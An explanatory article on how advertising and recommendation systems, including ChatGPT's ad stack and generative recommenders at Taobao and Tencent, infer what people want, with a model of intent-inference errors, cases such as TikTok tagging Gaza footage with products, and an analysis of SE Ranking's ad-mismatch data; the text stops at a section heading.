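# When Shopping and Advertising AI Misreads What People Want and Nobody Reports It

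## How a system turns what you read or ask into something to buy

A content-to-commerce system is software that takes what a person is reading, watching or asking and returns a product, an offer or an advertisement. Publishers, streaming services, shops and chatbot companies run these systems because that material often gives a clue to what the person might buy. Somebody reading about tents, for example, may well need one. The software has the article, video frame or question, and perhaps a record of what the person did before, but it must infer what the person is trying to do at that moment, which people in the field call intent. When the inference is wrong, the person usually scrolls past an ill-fitting ad and tells nobody. For researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, this is an everyday case of software acting on a mistaken estimate of somebody's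 purpose, at very large scale and with very little harm from each mistake.

The oldest form in wide use is the ad beside a web article. In contextual advertising, software picks this ad based on the page's content rather than the reader's history. Google made this routine in the 2000s with AdSense, which scans a publisher's pages and fills reserved spaces with matching ads. In a newer form, a viewer pauses a video, image-recognition software identifies an item such as a jacket or a lamp in the frame, and a panel lists similar things for sale. The most recent form is the sponsored card under a chatbot's answer. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot to carry such cards, reaches 1.2 billion people a week according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), though not all of them see ads.

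### From an article to an ad

Suppose a woman inherits her grandfather's mechanical watch, which no longer runs. She finds an article on how to clean and oil an old movement, and halfway down the page she sees an ad for a new smartwatch. Ads commonly reach readers this way.

The ad software first converts the article into a form it can compare with other things, usually an embedding. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text or a picture, so that similar contents get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is close to 1 for near matches and close to 0 for unrelated contents. The article on the old watch movement gets an embedding similar to those of other texts about watches, including product pages. Many systems also represent the reader,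 using her purchases, searches and clicks, but strictly contextual systems do not.

The system next infers what the reader wants. Older systems have no separate component for this. A model trained on logs of past clicks predicts which ads people click beside which pages, and any assumption about what readers want is implicit in its weights. In newer systems, a language model may write the assumption out, as a phrase like "interested in wristwatches". Either way, the evidence in this case suggests a purchase, although the reader wants to keep the watch she has. The page is full of words such as dial, strap and crystal, and if most people who clicked an ad on similar pages clicked one for a watch, the model will favor watch ads.

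An advertising system can hold millions of ads and has a fraction of a second to choose, so a fast, rough search first cuts the collection to perhaps a few hundred candidates. The standard tool is an approximate nearest-neighbor index, which groups embeddings in advance so the software compares the page with only a small part of the collection. The ads for the smartwatch and for a watchmaker who does repairs by mail both remain after this search.

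What happens to the candidates depends on who is paying. A shop that recommends its own stock ranks them by some prediction, such as the probability of a click or a sale. Where advertisers compete for the space, an auction decides, and many auctions weight each bid by the system's estimate of relevance. Say the smartwatch maker bids $4.00 per click and gets a relevance weight of 0.6, while the watchmaker bids $2.00 and gets 0.9. The ad with the highest product of bid and weight wins, so the smartwatch (2.4) beats the repair service (1.8). If the auction also follows a second-price rule, the winner pays only the least that would still have won. With b for bids and r for weights, a winner i with runner-up j pays

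b_j r_j / r_i = 1.8 / 0.6 = $3.00.

In this example, the system's estimate ranked the repair service higher, but the smartwatch ad won because its advertiser bid more. An ill-fitting ad can therefore come from a wrong estimate of what the reader wants, or from a sound estimate outweighed by a larger bid. The last step, display, puts the winning ad into the page. The reader sees a picture of a smartwatch but not the estimates and bids behind it, so the two cases look the same.

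### What "generative" changes

In the late 2000s many recommender systems relied on matrix factorization, which gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the lists together reproduces past ratings or purchases. Later systems used deep neural networks. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind a recommender on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, says both methods fit patterns in behavior logs without explicitly reasoning about what the person intends. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes the design used in industry over the past decade as a cascade in which one model retrieves candidates, others rank them in successive rounds, and engineers tune each model separately. Tencent's version serves hundreds of millions of people a day from collections of tens to hundreds of millions of items,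 with a few tens of milliseconds for each stage. The Tencent team argues that such models are weakest for new users, rare items and requests with ambiguous intent, because they depend on which items people have clicked together and contain little knowledge of the items themselves.

Both companies now run the alternative, generative recommendation. A model generates the next item, or a description of the person's interests, instead of only scoring a list it is given.

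To generate an item, a model needs a way to represent it as tokens. A cascade traditionally gives each item an arbitrary number, so nothing in the numbers 4,817,220 and 93 shows that the two items are similar. A semantic ID is a short code of tokens, built so that similar items share tokens. One common way to build it is residual quantization. An encoder computes an embedding of the product from its title and picture. A clustering algorithm has already sorted all such embeddings into, say, 256 groups, and the number of the nearest group center becomes the first token. The method then subtracts that center from the embedding and finds the center nearest to the remainder, called the residual, in a second set of 256, which gives the second token. A third round gives the third. Three tokens with 256 values each allow 256³ codes, about 16.8 million. A dress watch might have the code 41-7-200 and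 a diving watch 41-7-18, while a smartwatch, grouped with fitness bands, might have 90-3-55.

Once items have such codes, a model can produce a recommendation much as a language model produces a sentence. Given a history and context h, it computes a probability for each possible first token, then for each second token given the first, and so on:

P(c₁, c₂, c₃ | h) = P(c₁ | h) · P(c₂ | c₁, h) · P(c₃ | c₁, c₂, h).

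At each position, the software keeps a handful of the most probable partial codes, called the beam, and drops the rest. If the first token is wrong, the model makes every later choice in the wrong part of the catalog, however good those choices are. For example, a beam that holds only codes beginning with 90 can lead to an excellent smartwatch but never to a set of watchmaker's screwdrivers. The Tencent team considers this a defect of the method and calls the result semantic drift. It built one of its models, BARGE, partly to counter this drift by ranking partial codes again and decoding along two separate paths. BARGE now supplies candidates in production, where it raised click-through by 0.60 percent and total reading time by 1.70 percent without adding parameters or increasing response time.

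Another Tencent model, HiGR, generates a whole list at once. It plans the list first and then fills in each item, because people see the items together, and one that scores well alone may be the fifth of its kind on the screen. HiGR's live gains were also modest, up to 0.68 percent in click-through and 0.56 percent in advertising revenue. The team's largest reported gain in advertising revenue, 1.71 percent, came from a third model, CCFormer, which uses the architecture of language models but still scores each candidate, as older systems do. The team calls this "generative-paradigm ranking" to distinguish it from end-to-end generation. Companies are generally less careful with the term, and a product labeled "generative" may not use a model to compose its recommendations.

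On Taobao's home page, RecGPT-V2 generates a description of the shopper. It starts with the shopper's whole record on the site, on average 32,000 tokens of text, and compresses it to about 11,000. One sample profile, of a 28-year-old woman in Beijing, includes her star sign, her Chinese zodiac animal, the knee-high boots she bought three years ago, a retro Bluetooth speaker she searched for two years ago and a loose sweater she clicked on last year. A planning model divides the question of what the shopper may want now among several expert models, which can also use the weather, the season and trending events. An arbiter model then chooses a set of tags that name kinds of product. A more conventional recommender looks for catalog items that fit the tags, and a language model writes an explanation of the recommendation for the shopper.

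In a live test against the previous version, RecGPT-V2 raised click-through by about 3 percent and transaction volume by about 2 percent. When human evaluators judged its tags, the pass rate rose by about 24 percent. These results are useful to a shop, but they are weaker evidence that the inferred interests are right, since a click shows that a product attracted somebody and a pass shows that a tag looked sensible to an evaluator. Neither test required asking shoppers what they had come for. Part of the training didn't require it either, because the team taught the system to work from compressed records by treating what its language model wrote from the uncompressed ones as the correct answer.

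Language models that reason at length are too slow to run while a home page loads, so Tencent runs the reasoning ahead of time. A large model periodically works out a person's likely interests and stores them as codes called semantic IDs, which a faster model uses as hints when the person opens the app. These hints cannot reflect what the person has done since they were prepared. Among new users, the share of showings that led to a conversion, roughly a wanted action such as a purchase, rose by 13.09 percent. New users have the least history, so it is plausible that general knowledge about people and products helps most with them.

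### How OpenAI selects ads for ChatGPT

In ChatGPT, a conversation takes the place of the article. Ads go to people on the free and lower-cost plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, which the education company DeepLearning.AI published when OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in early 2026. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads do not appear on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, or on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18, using either age information on the account or a prediction of age. The ad appears below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link.

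Search advertisers have traditionally bid on keywords, so a search for "watch repair" triggers ads from those who bid on that phrase. According to OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*, advertisers on ChatGPT instead write context hints, which describe the conversations, topics or keywords for which their product may be relevant. The hints guide the matching, but OpenAI warns that they are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee a match with particular conversations. The system combines them with the ad's headline and description, the linked page, and "the context and intent of the current conversation". If the person has left ad personalization on, it also uses selected signals from their other use of ChatGPT.

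A smartwatch seller might write the hint "people asking about watches, straps or telling the time". If the woman with the stopped watch asks ChatGPT how to free a stuck balance wheel, her question fits that hint quite well. The hint names a topic, and people ask about a topic for many different reasons. The seller also has some reason to keep the hint broad, because OpenAI advises advertisers to "build for coverage" and to supply many versions of an ad, so that the system finds more occasions when one of them may be relevant.

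Advertisers set a maximum bid per thousand showings or per click, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click. A relevance-weighted, second-price auction, like the one in the watch example, then chooses among the eligible ads. The help page gives no formula for the weights, so an outsider cannot work out from it how far a high bid can make up for low relevance.

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI published a longer account of its ad system, listed on its *Engineering* newsroom page as *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), published the next day, describes the sequence. Software turns the conversation's context into search queries and embeddings and looks up possible ads in approximate-neighbor indexes. A language model further trained for the task interprets the chat and nominates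 candidates. Separate checks test each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, while filters apply policy and targeting rules, control budgets and remove duplicates. An auction tool, not the language model, sets placement and price. A final check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes the central component as a custom "orchestrator" that interprets intent over several turns of a conversation, so the system uses more than the last question.

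The advertising system runs separately from the models that write ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this separation protects users because advertising does not influence the answers, and EconoTimes adds that a delay in the advertising system does not hold up the reply. The separation also means that a good answer is poor evidence that the ad will be good. ChatGPT can explain a mechanical watch's balance wheel well while a different model, working from the same conversation, suggests an ad for a smartwatch.

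The system has kept changing since that account. On October 26 OpenAI opened a beta ad format with four to six pictures to all advertisers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported on October 21 that OpenAI could alter headlines, resize images, translate text and change the page an ad links to, all to make the ad more relevant. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (2026) reported that these "creative enhancements" were on by default by October 30, though advertisers could opt out. An advertiser who doesn't opt out may therefore not know the exact wording a given person saw. In early November The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two companies whose software places ads across many websites would help sell ChatGPT's unused ad space. Advertisers set budgets and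 bids through that software, while OpenAI's own system still controls the ads. The market also grew from just over 40 countries at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), to 89 by late October.

### Who sees which figures

Online advertising relies on counts of impressions, clicks and conversions. If an ad for the smartwatch has 100,000 impressions and 800 clicks, its click-through rate is 0.8 percent, and if 20 of those clicks lead to a sale, it has 20 conversions. The woman with the stopped watch adds one impression but no click or conversion. In ChatGPT, the person, the advertiser and OpenAI each have a different part of the information.

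| | What it is | The person | The advertiser | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | One showing of one ad to one person | Only their own | Totals | All |
| Click-through rate | Clicks divided by impressions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversion | A purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser wants | Only their own | Totals | Those that the advertiser's site reports back |
| Dismissal | The person closes or hides the ad | Only their own | Not in the standard reports | Yes |
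| Conversation | The text around the ad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intent | What the person is trying to do | Yes | No | Only as an inference |

The advertiser's column is based on Ads Manager, OpenAI's reporting tool, which shows impressions, clicks, spending, click-through rate, average prices and conversions. To count conversions, the advertiser tracks purchases and sign-ups with a pixel, a small piece of code on its website, or sends the same information from its own servers. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* says advertisers get aggregated results and no access to conversations. This is good for privacy, but it also means the smartwatch seller cannot find out that its ad appeared under a question about repairing an heirloom.

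Most advertisers would not lose money on that showing. Advertisers who pay by the click owe nothing for an ad that nobody clicks, and OpenAI says that by the end of August 2026 most ChatGPT campaigns used bidding for clicks or outcomes. Only advertisers who pay each time an ad is shown are charged for ads that people ignore.

Dismissals are the only count in the table that records displeasure. People can close an ad in ChatGPT and give feedback on it. In a March 26, 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI cited "low dismissal rates" among the encouraging results of its first tests. The rates could be low because people found the ads relevant, or because they found them irrelevant but not worth the effort of closing.

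## What it means to get someone's intent wrong

Whether an ad was relevant depends on the person's intent, but researchers use that word for several different things. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) reviewed 85 papers and found that few define the term. Some researchers mean an interest in a topic or product category, and others mean little more than the last few things a person clicked. Jannach and Zanker reserve the word for a person's immediate motivation or goal. That sense is more useful for judging an ad, because an interest in watches can last for decades, while the intent to repair an old one may last an afternoon.

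### The gap between estimated and actual value

Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, offer a model that helps make the idea exact. They work at Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures of things they like. For one person at one moment, the model has these parts:

- Θ is the person's intent. It is hidden, it can change from one moment to the next, and it takes the form of a probability distribution over the inputs the person might give.
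- x is the input that the system observes, such as a search query.
- y is the output, such as a set of recommended items.
- u = U(y | x, Θ) is the true utility of the output, meaning its value to the person given that intent.
- û is the system's estimate of that utility, which depends on x, on an inferred intent Θ̂ and on any feedback the system has.

The model fits advertising too, with the article or conversation as x. The estimate û can differ from u for many reasons, and Herlihy and colleagues leave the difference undivided. One step of algebra isolates the part that comes from intent. Write Û(y | x, Θ) for the estimate the same system would produce if it had the true intent. Then

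û − u = [Û(y | x, Θ̂) − Û(y | x, Θ)] + [Û(y | x, Θ) − U(y | x, Θ)].

Only the intent changes inside the left bracket, so that bracket measures the effect of a wrong estimate of intent. The right bracket holds every other mistake, such as overrating a badly made product.

Suppose the woman cleaning her grandfather's watch could have only two purposes, buying a watch or repairing one. A smartwatch ad is worth 1 to a buyer and 0 to a repairer, and an ad for watchmaker's screwdrivers is worth the reverse. If the system puts the probability of buying at 80 percent, it values the smartwatch ad at 0.8 and the screwdriver ad at 0.2, so it shows the smartwatch ad, which is worth 0 to her. With her true intent, the system would have valued that ad at 0 too, so the whole gap of 0.8 between the estimated and true values comes from misreading her intent. Suppose instead that the system identifies her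 purpose correctly and shows the screwdriver ad, which it values at 1, but the screwdrivers' tips bend and the ad's true value is 0.3. The gap is then 0.7, and none of it comes from misreading her intent.

An intent-inference error is an output chosen for a purpose the person did not have. One can test for it by asking whether the system would still choose the same output if its estimate of the person's intent were replaced with the true intent, while the catalog, the bids and everything else stayed the same. If it would choose something else, or nothing, the original output was an intent-inference error. The test has to let the system show nothing, because a system that must fill every space might show the same useless ad either way, and the test would miss the error.

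The test does not count the auction in which the smartwatch maker outbid the watchmaker as a misreading of intent, because the system's estimate already favored the repair service. It also does not count lucky guesses. For example, a system might mistake the woman for a professional watchmaker but still make a suitable offer by showing her screwdrivers.

Some newer systems write out the inferred intent as a phrase, and an operator can run something close to this test by editing that phrase. Many systems have no such phrase. Some have hidden variables that researchers call latent intents, but Jannach and Zanker warn that it may be unclear whether these correspond to any intent people have. An outsider can only change the input, for example by telling a chatbot "I'm keeping this watch and don't want a new one" and checking whether the ad changes. If it does, the system had probably assumed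 a different purpose. If it doesn't, the outsider learns little, since a high bid or a small collection of ads could also keep the ad the same.

### Five ways for an offer to miss

| Case | What the person is doing | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic | Reading about a neighborhood watch group | Wristwatches |
| Wrong task | Repairing an old watch | A smartwatch |
| Wrong time | Reading the manual of a watch bought last week | More watches |
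| No wish to buy | Writing a school essay on how clocks changed factory work | A wall clock |
| Nothing suitable in stock | Looking for a mainspring for a 1940s watch | A smartwatch |

A wrong topic is the easiest of these for an outsider to spot, and probably the easiest for a language model to avoid, because the surrounding text shows which meaning of "watch" applies. A wrong task is harder to avoid, because the same text can fit several tasks. Jannach and Zanker give the example of Amazon's "Customers who bought ... also bought" lists, which can contain alternatives to a product or accessories for it. The method isn't designed to find out which of these the person wants. *AgenticShop* (2026), a benchmark for AI shopping agents, separates people who want a specific item, such as "ILLY capsule coffee", from people who have only a category in mind and want to compare options. Someone who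 has already chosen a coffee would find a page of other coffees a nuisance.

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, gives an example of how timing can make a recommendation wrong. A shopper searches for t-shirts, looks at a few and buys one. More t-shirts may be a sensible recommendation that day, but the same browsing history should lead to different recommendations in June and in December. Shopify therefore gives its recommendation model the time of each past event and of the current session. In a live test of one version, orders rose by 0.94 percent and conversions by 0.71 percent, though that version contained other improvements.

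Under the swap test, showing a shopper t-shirts in December is an intent-inference error if she no longer wants them. The date alone isn't enough to tell. A shopper in Melbourne, or one packing for a beach holiday, may want t-shirts in December, and a model that has learned the northern seasons could wrongly infer that she doesn't. Jannach and Zanker distinguish context, such as the time and place, from intent, which is a person's inner motivation. Context can make an intent more or less likely, and Shopify's change makes better use of context.

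People who don't want to buy anything are a particular problem for software that can only suggest things to buy. *RAISE* (2026), a paper on costly signals from language models, includes a prompt that instructs a model to read a shopper's recent behavior and return exactly three hypotheses about "immediate purchase motivations", most urgent first. If the shopper has viewed products without adding any to the cart, the model must give each hypothesis a confidence below 0.5 and use "just browsing" as the third. The prompt therefore allows for a shopper who wants nothing, but only after the model has proposed two other motives.

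A system may estimate someone's intent correctly and still show a bad result because nothing suitable is in stock. That is not an intent-inference error. Herlihy and colleagues write that when a request has no good match, a generative model may invent an item that fits or drop some of the person's conditions. If someone asks for a "mainspring for a 1940s watch", dropping "for a 1940s watch" might lead to a spring that doesn't fit, and dropping "mainspring" too might lead to a smartwatch. Perhaps the system should have shown nothing, but then the fault is in its standard for showing an ad.

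Someone who asks about an old watch and sees an ad for a new one can't tell whether the system misread the request or had no suitable ad to show, because neither the inferred intent nor the list of rejected ads is visible. Somebody with access to the system could add a suitable mainspring to the collection and run the request again. If the system then chooses the mainspring, its intent estimate was probably good enough. Ad systems are especially likely to lack a suitable item because their collections hold only what somebody is paying to promote, and nobody may be bidding to sell mainsprings. The number of ill-fitting ads therefore doesn't measure how often a system misreads intent.

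### Dresses on footage from Gaza

In September 2025 TikTok was testing a feature called Find Similar. When a viewer paused a video, a prompt appeared, and tapping it brought up similar-looking videos and products from TikTok Shop. Sato, in *TikTok is tagging videos from Gaza with TikTok Shop products*, describes a Turkish broadcaster's video of a Palestinian woman walking through rubble, wailing and asking where her three daughters, husband and cousin are. She had gone out for flour and come back to find her home collapsed. The feature's suggestions for this video included a "Dubai Middle East Turkish Elegant Lace-Up Dress" and products resembling her head covering and handbag.

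The image recognition worked, in that the products looked like what she was wearing. The mistake was to treat a pause as a sign of possible interest in buying what was on the screen. People pause a video to read a caption, to answer the door or because they can't bear to watch any more. For nearly anyone watching this video, the right output was no prompt, so showing one was an intent-inference error of the no-wish-to-buy kind. The products are a slightly harder case because they appeared only after a viewer tapped "Find Similar". Those who tapped it were asking for something, but it could well have been more footage from Gaza, and probably few of them wanted the dress.

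TikTok replied that this was a limited test and that the feature "should not have appeared on these videos". Engadget's *TikTok is tagging videos from Gaza with product recommendations* similarly blamed a lack of thought about which types of video to include. Excluding war footage would remove the worst cases, but the feature would still treat a pause on any other video as possible interest in shopping. It is also hard to decide what else to exclude. Sato found the prompt on a video in which the children's entertainer Ms. Rachel says that standing up for kids matters more than her career, and the feature picked out her striped dress. A filter that looks for rubble would miss this video because it shows a woman talking to a camera.

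Wassel (2026) reports in *TikTok to add AI-powered discovery and one-click checkout* that by October 2026 TikTok was planning a simpler checkout and a conversational AI agent for shopping. Such an agent could at least ask people what they want.

### Gifts, idle browsing and wants that the ad creates

Suppose a man who owns three diving watches wants to buy his mother a present and types "watch" into a shop's search box. *IntentTune* (Aiyappa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied queries like this at eBay, where many searches don't specify a gender, age group or size. It found that overall demand among all users was not enough to fill in the missing details reliably, and that a person's own signals, especially earlier searches, worked better. Using those signals should help on most days, but it makes an error more likely when this man shops for his mother, because his history is all about him.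 Offering him a men's diving watch would be an intent-inference error even if it was the best guess anybody could have made from the evidence. The quality of the evidence still matters for deciding whom to blame and what to fix.

Idle browsing is harder to judge because the intent is vague. People sometimes wander through an online shop for inspiration, which in the Pinterest model corresponds to a broad distribution, where many different products have some value. The system usually errs here by narrowing the possibilities too far. If somebody opens one picture of a stroller out of curiosity and the shop fills the next page with strollers, it has wrongly inferred that they are shopping for a baby. A varied page would have suited them, though it would be of little use to the woman with the stopped watch, who has a definite problem.

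Curiosity also makes clicks hard to interpret. The woman might click on the smartwatch ad only to see whether the watch really costs $900. The system records a success and may treat her as more interested in smartwatches from then on. But whether it got her intent wrong depends on the purpose she had when it chose the ad.

Sometimes the ad creates the want. Say she wants to repair a watch but clicks on a smartwatch ad, reads about the heart monitor, buys the smartwatch and is still delighted with it a year later. The ad was still an error, even though she is better off, because a system that knew she wanted a repair would have shown her something else. Many advertisers would object that creating wants is their job, and they have a point. If a company knowingly shows smartwatches to people who aren't shopping, hoping to persuade a few, it hasn't mistaken their intent. But the sale isn't evidence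 that the system correctly inferred what she came for.

### Faults that resemble a misreading

Some irrelevant ads appear because a company finds them profitable. In a lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told his executives to "accept more defects", Fortune (2023) reported. Amazon used "defects" internally to mean irrelevant ads. According to the complaint, ads brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. In two of the complaint's examples, reported by Vice, a search for "Seahawks t-shirt" returned an ad for a Los Angeles Lakers t-shirt, and a search for "water bottles" returned an ad for buck urine in the first sponsored slot.

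Somebody who types "Seahawks t-shirt" has stated their intent plainly. If Amazon's software ranked the Lakers shirt first only because the seller bid more, a better estimate of intent would not have changed the ranking, and the fault was deliberate steering. The software may instead have treated the two shirts as roughly interchangeable because both are team merchandise. In that case the ad was an error in inferring intent, and according to the FTC, management had decided to tolerate such errors. A company can therefore be responsible for errors it didn't choose individually.

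Offensive placements are a separate problem, because an ad can match a reader's intent and still be in terrible taste. If an ad for cheap flights appears beside a report of a plane crash, the software has identified the topic correctly, and a few readers may even be planning a trip. The dresses shown on the Gaza video were both unwanted and offensive. Almost no viewer was looking to buy one, and showing them would have insulted the woman in the video even if someone had been.

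Herlihy and colleagues classify harms in a way that partly overlaps with errors of intent. For requests that a user initiates, they list three kinds, all of which involve sensitive attributes such as body size, skin tone or sexual orientation:

- The output can be derogatory, as when "plus-size dress ideas" leads to "outfits for chubby women". Here the system identified the purpose and insulted the person.
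- It can erase or alter an attribute, as when "bi pride outfit ideas" leads to shirts with gay pride flags.
- It can ignore an attribute that the person mentioned on purpose, as when somebody asks for makeup for darker skin and the results don't take this into account. The researchers call this a quality-of-service harm.

A system that alters or ignores an attribute serves a different purpose from the one the person had, so many of these cases are also intent-inference errors. In a more direct example from the paper, the language model GPT-4 Turbo responded to the query "food for short men" by suggesting "best diet for increasing height", although nothing in the query indicates that the man wants to be taller. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, from models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how often such errors occur. A smartwatch ad beside a repair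 article falls outside the three kinds because it involves no sensitive attribute.

The same researchers describe a harm they call sanitization, which can cause an error before a system infers anything about the person. They asked the model GPT-4o to write a brief caption, in a positive tone where possible, for a picture of an outdoor area strewn with trash and used syringes. The caption invited people to keep their communities "clean and green" and didn't mention the syringes. A system that matched products to this caption would start from the wrong topic, even if its later steps worked well.

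### Does intent have a true value?

The swap test replaces the estimated intent with the true one, and a skeptic can deny that a true one exists. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) provides the best support for this objection. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will put it somewhere else.

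Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. Somebody is watching a series of items, such as short videos. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next one regardless. Each wanted item is worth v̄ on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent on something else. The expected number of items in a visit, T, and the expected net benefit to the forward-looking self, S, are

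T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the person stays away. Set v̄ = 2 and W = 1 and compare two people. For the first, q = 0.9 and p = 0, so she watches ten videos on average, wants all of them and gains 10. For the second, q = 5/6 and p = 0.8. She also watches ten on average but wants only six, so she gains 6 from those six and loses 4 on the rest, for a net benefit of 2. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish between them.

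The same conflict arises in shopping. If the woman with the stopped watch buys the smartwatch at midnight and regrets it the next morning, her two selves disagree about whether she wanted it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, but they present this as a perspective they adopt, not a finding. A skeptic can say that whether the ad misread her depends on which self the person judging it prefers.

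Purposes also vary in generality. The woman wants to free a stuck balance wheel, to get her grandfather's watch running, and perhaps to have a working watch on her wrist. A smartwatch would serve the last purpose well.

The objection that intent has no true value is serious, but it goes further than Kleinberg and colleagues do. They argue that platforms mistake what people do for what people want, which would make no sense if there were no fact about what people want. Their argument shows only that clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of intent.

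Some evidence also suggests that people can say what they came for. Jannach and Zanker describe a study in which Spotify asked a sample of three million users why they were using the app that day. More than 100,000 answered, choosing among six reasons that the researchers had drawn from interviews, and the survey also revealed reasons that the interviews had missed. But only a few percent of the users responded, and the list of options may have shaped their answers.

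The survey also covers a study on a Chinese shopping site. Researchers asked customers about their intents, recorded their behavior, and trained a model to predict one from the other. The site then switched between recommendation methods according to the predicted intent. In a three-month live test, clicks, purchases and time spent on the recommendations all rose compared with a similar system that ignored intent. The predictions probably wouldn't have helped if the customers' answers had been noise. But an impulsive self can also inflate clicks and purchases, so the test can't show that the forward-looking self was better off.

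Many cases don't depend on how the dispute comes out. An observer who knew what a person was reading or asking, and what she would have said if asked, wouldn't have to choose between a viewer's two selves to see that neither opened a video of a grieving woman to find a dress. It is also often clear how general a person's aim is. Somebody who would be happy with any working watch has no reason to read about oiling a seventy-year-old one. Researchers can measure how often human judges agree about such cases, and a monitoring study at the retailer Target did so.

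This suggests counting an output as an intent-inference error only if it is wrong on every reasonable account of what the person wanted. The smartwatch ad beside the repair article counts, whatever she did next, but a running-shoe ad that leaves someone scrolling idly half tempted and half annoyed does not. Some of the excluded cases will be real errors, so this rule will tend to undercount them.

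## How often ChatGPT's ads miss the question

The clearest public measurement of how well ChatGPT's ads match the prompts they appear under comes from SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software. On July 23, 2026, the company collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that ads appeared for 12,974 of the prompts, or 25.94 percent. SE Ranking counted 14.35 percent of those ads as unrelated to the prompt's topic.

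### How SE Ranking counted a mismatch

SE Ranking computed an embedding for each prompt, ad and answer and used the cosine between embeddings to measure similarity. No particular cosine value separates relevant ads from irrelevant ones, so the company paired ads with random prompts from the dataset to find how similar an ad and a prompt are by chance. It counted an ad as a mismatch only if the ad's similarity to its own prompt fell within the range typical of these random pairs.

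An ad counts as a mismatch when its similarity to its own prompt is no higher than the top of the range in which random pairs usually score. Deda doesn't give that upper limit, so the following figures are invented. If random pairs usually score between 0.05 and 0.25, an electricity ad under a question about newspapers might score 0.12 and count as a mismatch, while a smartwatch ad under a question about repairing an old watch might score 0.50 and pass.

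The mismatch rate varied widely by subject. The last column below is an estimate based on the published rates and the rough number of prompts per subject.

| Subject area | Prompts that drew an ad | Ads counted as mismatches | Mismatched ads (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Not given | 2.6% | – |
| Travel | 14.96% | 4% | 15 |
| Healthcare | 28.69% | 5% | 36 |
| Relationships | 12.76% | 51.1% | 160 |
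| News and politics | 28.76% | 54.2% | 390 |
| All 20 areas | 25.94% | 14.35% | 1,860 |

Relationships, together with news and politics, accounted for about 8 percent of the ads but about 30 percent of the mismatches. In the other 18 areas, about 11 percent of the ads were mismatches.

The overall figure is an average of the mismatch rates in each area, weighted by that area's share of all the ads, so it depends on the mix of prompts. News and politics made up about 5.5 percent of the ads in this sample and contributed 3 percentage points to the total. If that area made up only 1 percent of the ads that real users see, it would contribute about half a point at the same mismatch rate.

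SE Ranking gave every area roughly the same number of prompts and reused a list from an earlier study of AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) notes that SE Ranking had picked those keywords because they trigger text ads in Google. The 14.35 percent rate therefore applies to one list of prompts on one day, and the rate for ChatGPT's users could be well above or below it. People also tend to write more than a few keywords to a chatbot, which should give the ad system more information.

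### Direct mail for newspaper readers

One prompt in the sample, "star ledger newspaper subscription", drew an ad for TXU Energy, which sells electricity to households in Texas. The *Star-Ledger* is a New Jersey newspaper. Another prompt, "best dating apps for serious relationship", drew an ad for Quince, a retailer of clothing, jewelry and beauty products.

The most frequent advertiser in news and politics was Stannp, a platform for sending direct mail, which is printed advertising posted to people's homes. Many prompts in this area were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions, and Deda suspects that the ad system picked up on concepts such as "mail", "subscription" and "publication". The topics are related, since publishers and direct mailers both send paper to a list of addresses. But as with the watch described earlier, the ad was for the wrong task, because someone looking for a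 newspaper wants something to read rather than a way to send mail.

Stannp is irrelevant to someone who wants to read a newspaper, so this looks like an intent-inference error. But the system may have identified the purpose correctly, found no newspaper among its advertisers and filled the space anyway. Deda considers a similar explanation, that OpenAI places ads in loosely related conversations when an advertiser has too few highly relevant ones, but she says the data can't confirm it.

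ChatGPT can't show a suitable ad for some relationship questions because OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits ads for dating apps. The changelog, which begins in March, lists no change to that rule. A person who asks for a dating app can get an ad for something else or no ad, and no ad is better. OpenAI also prohibits political advertising but doesn't list newspaper subscriptions among the banned products, so if ChatGPT had no newspaper ads to show, the likely reason is that few newspapers had bought any.

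SE Ranking found only 1,159 advertisers, compared with 2,930 in its AI Mode study, and a few companies dominated whole subjects. Hungryroot had 79.92 percent of the food and drink ads, and Booking.com 62.57 percent of the travel ads.

### Why the count probably misses many wrong guesses

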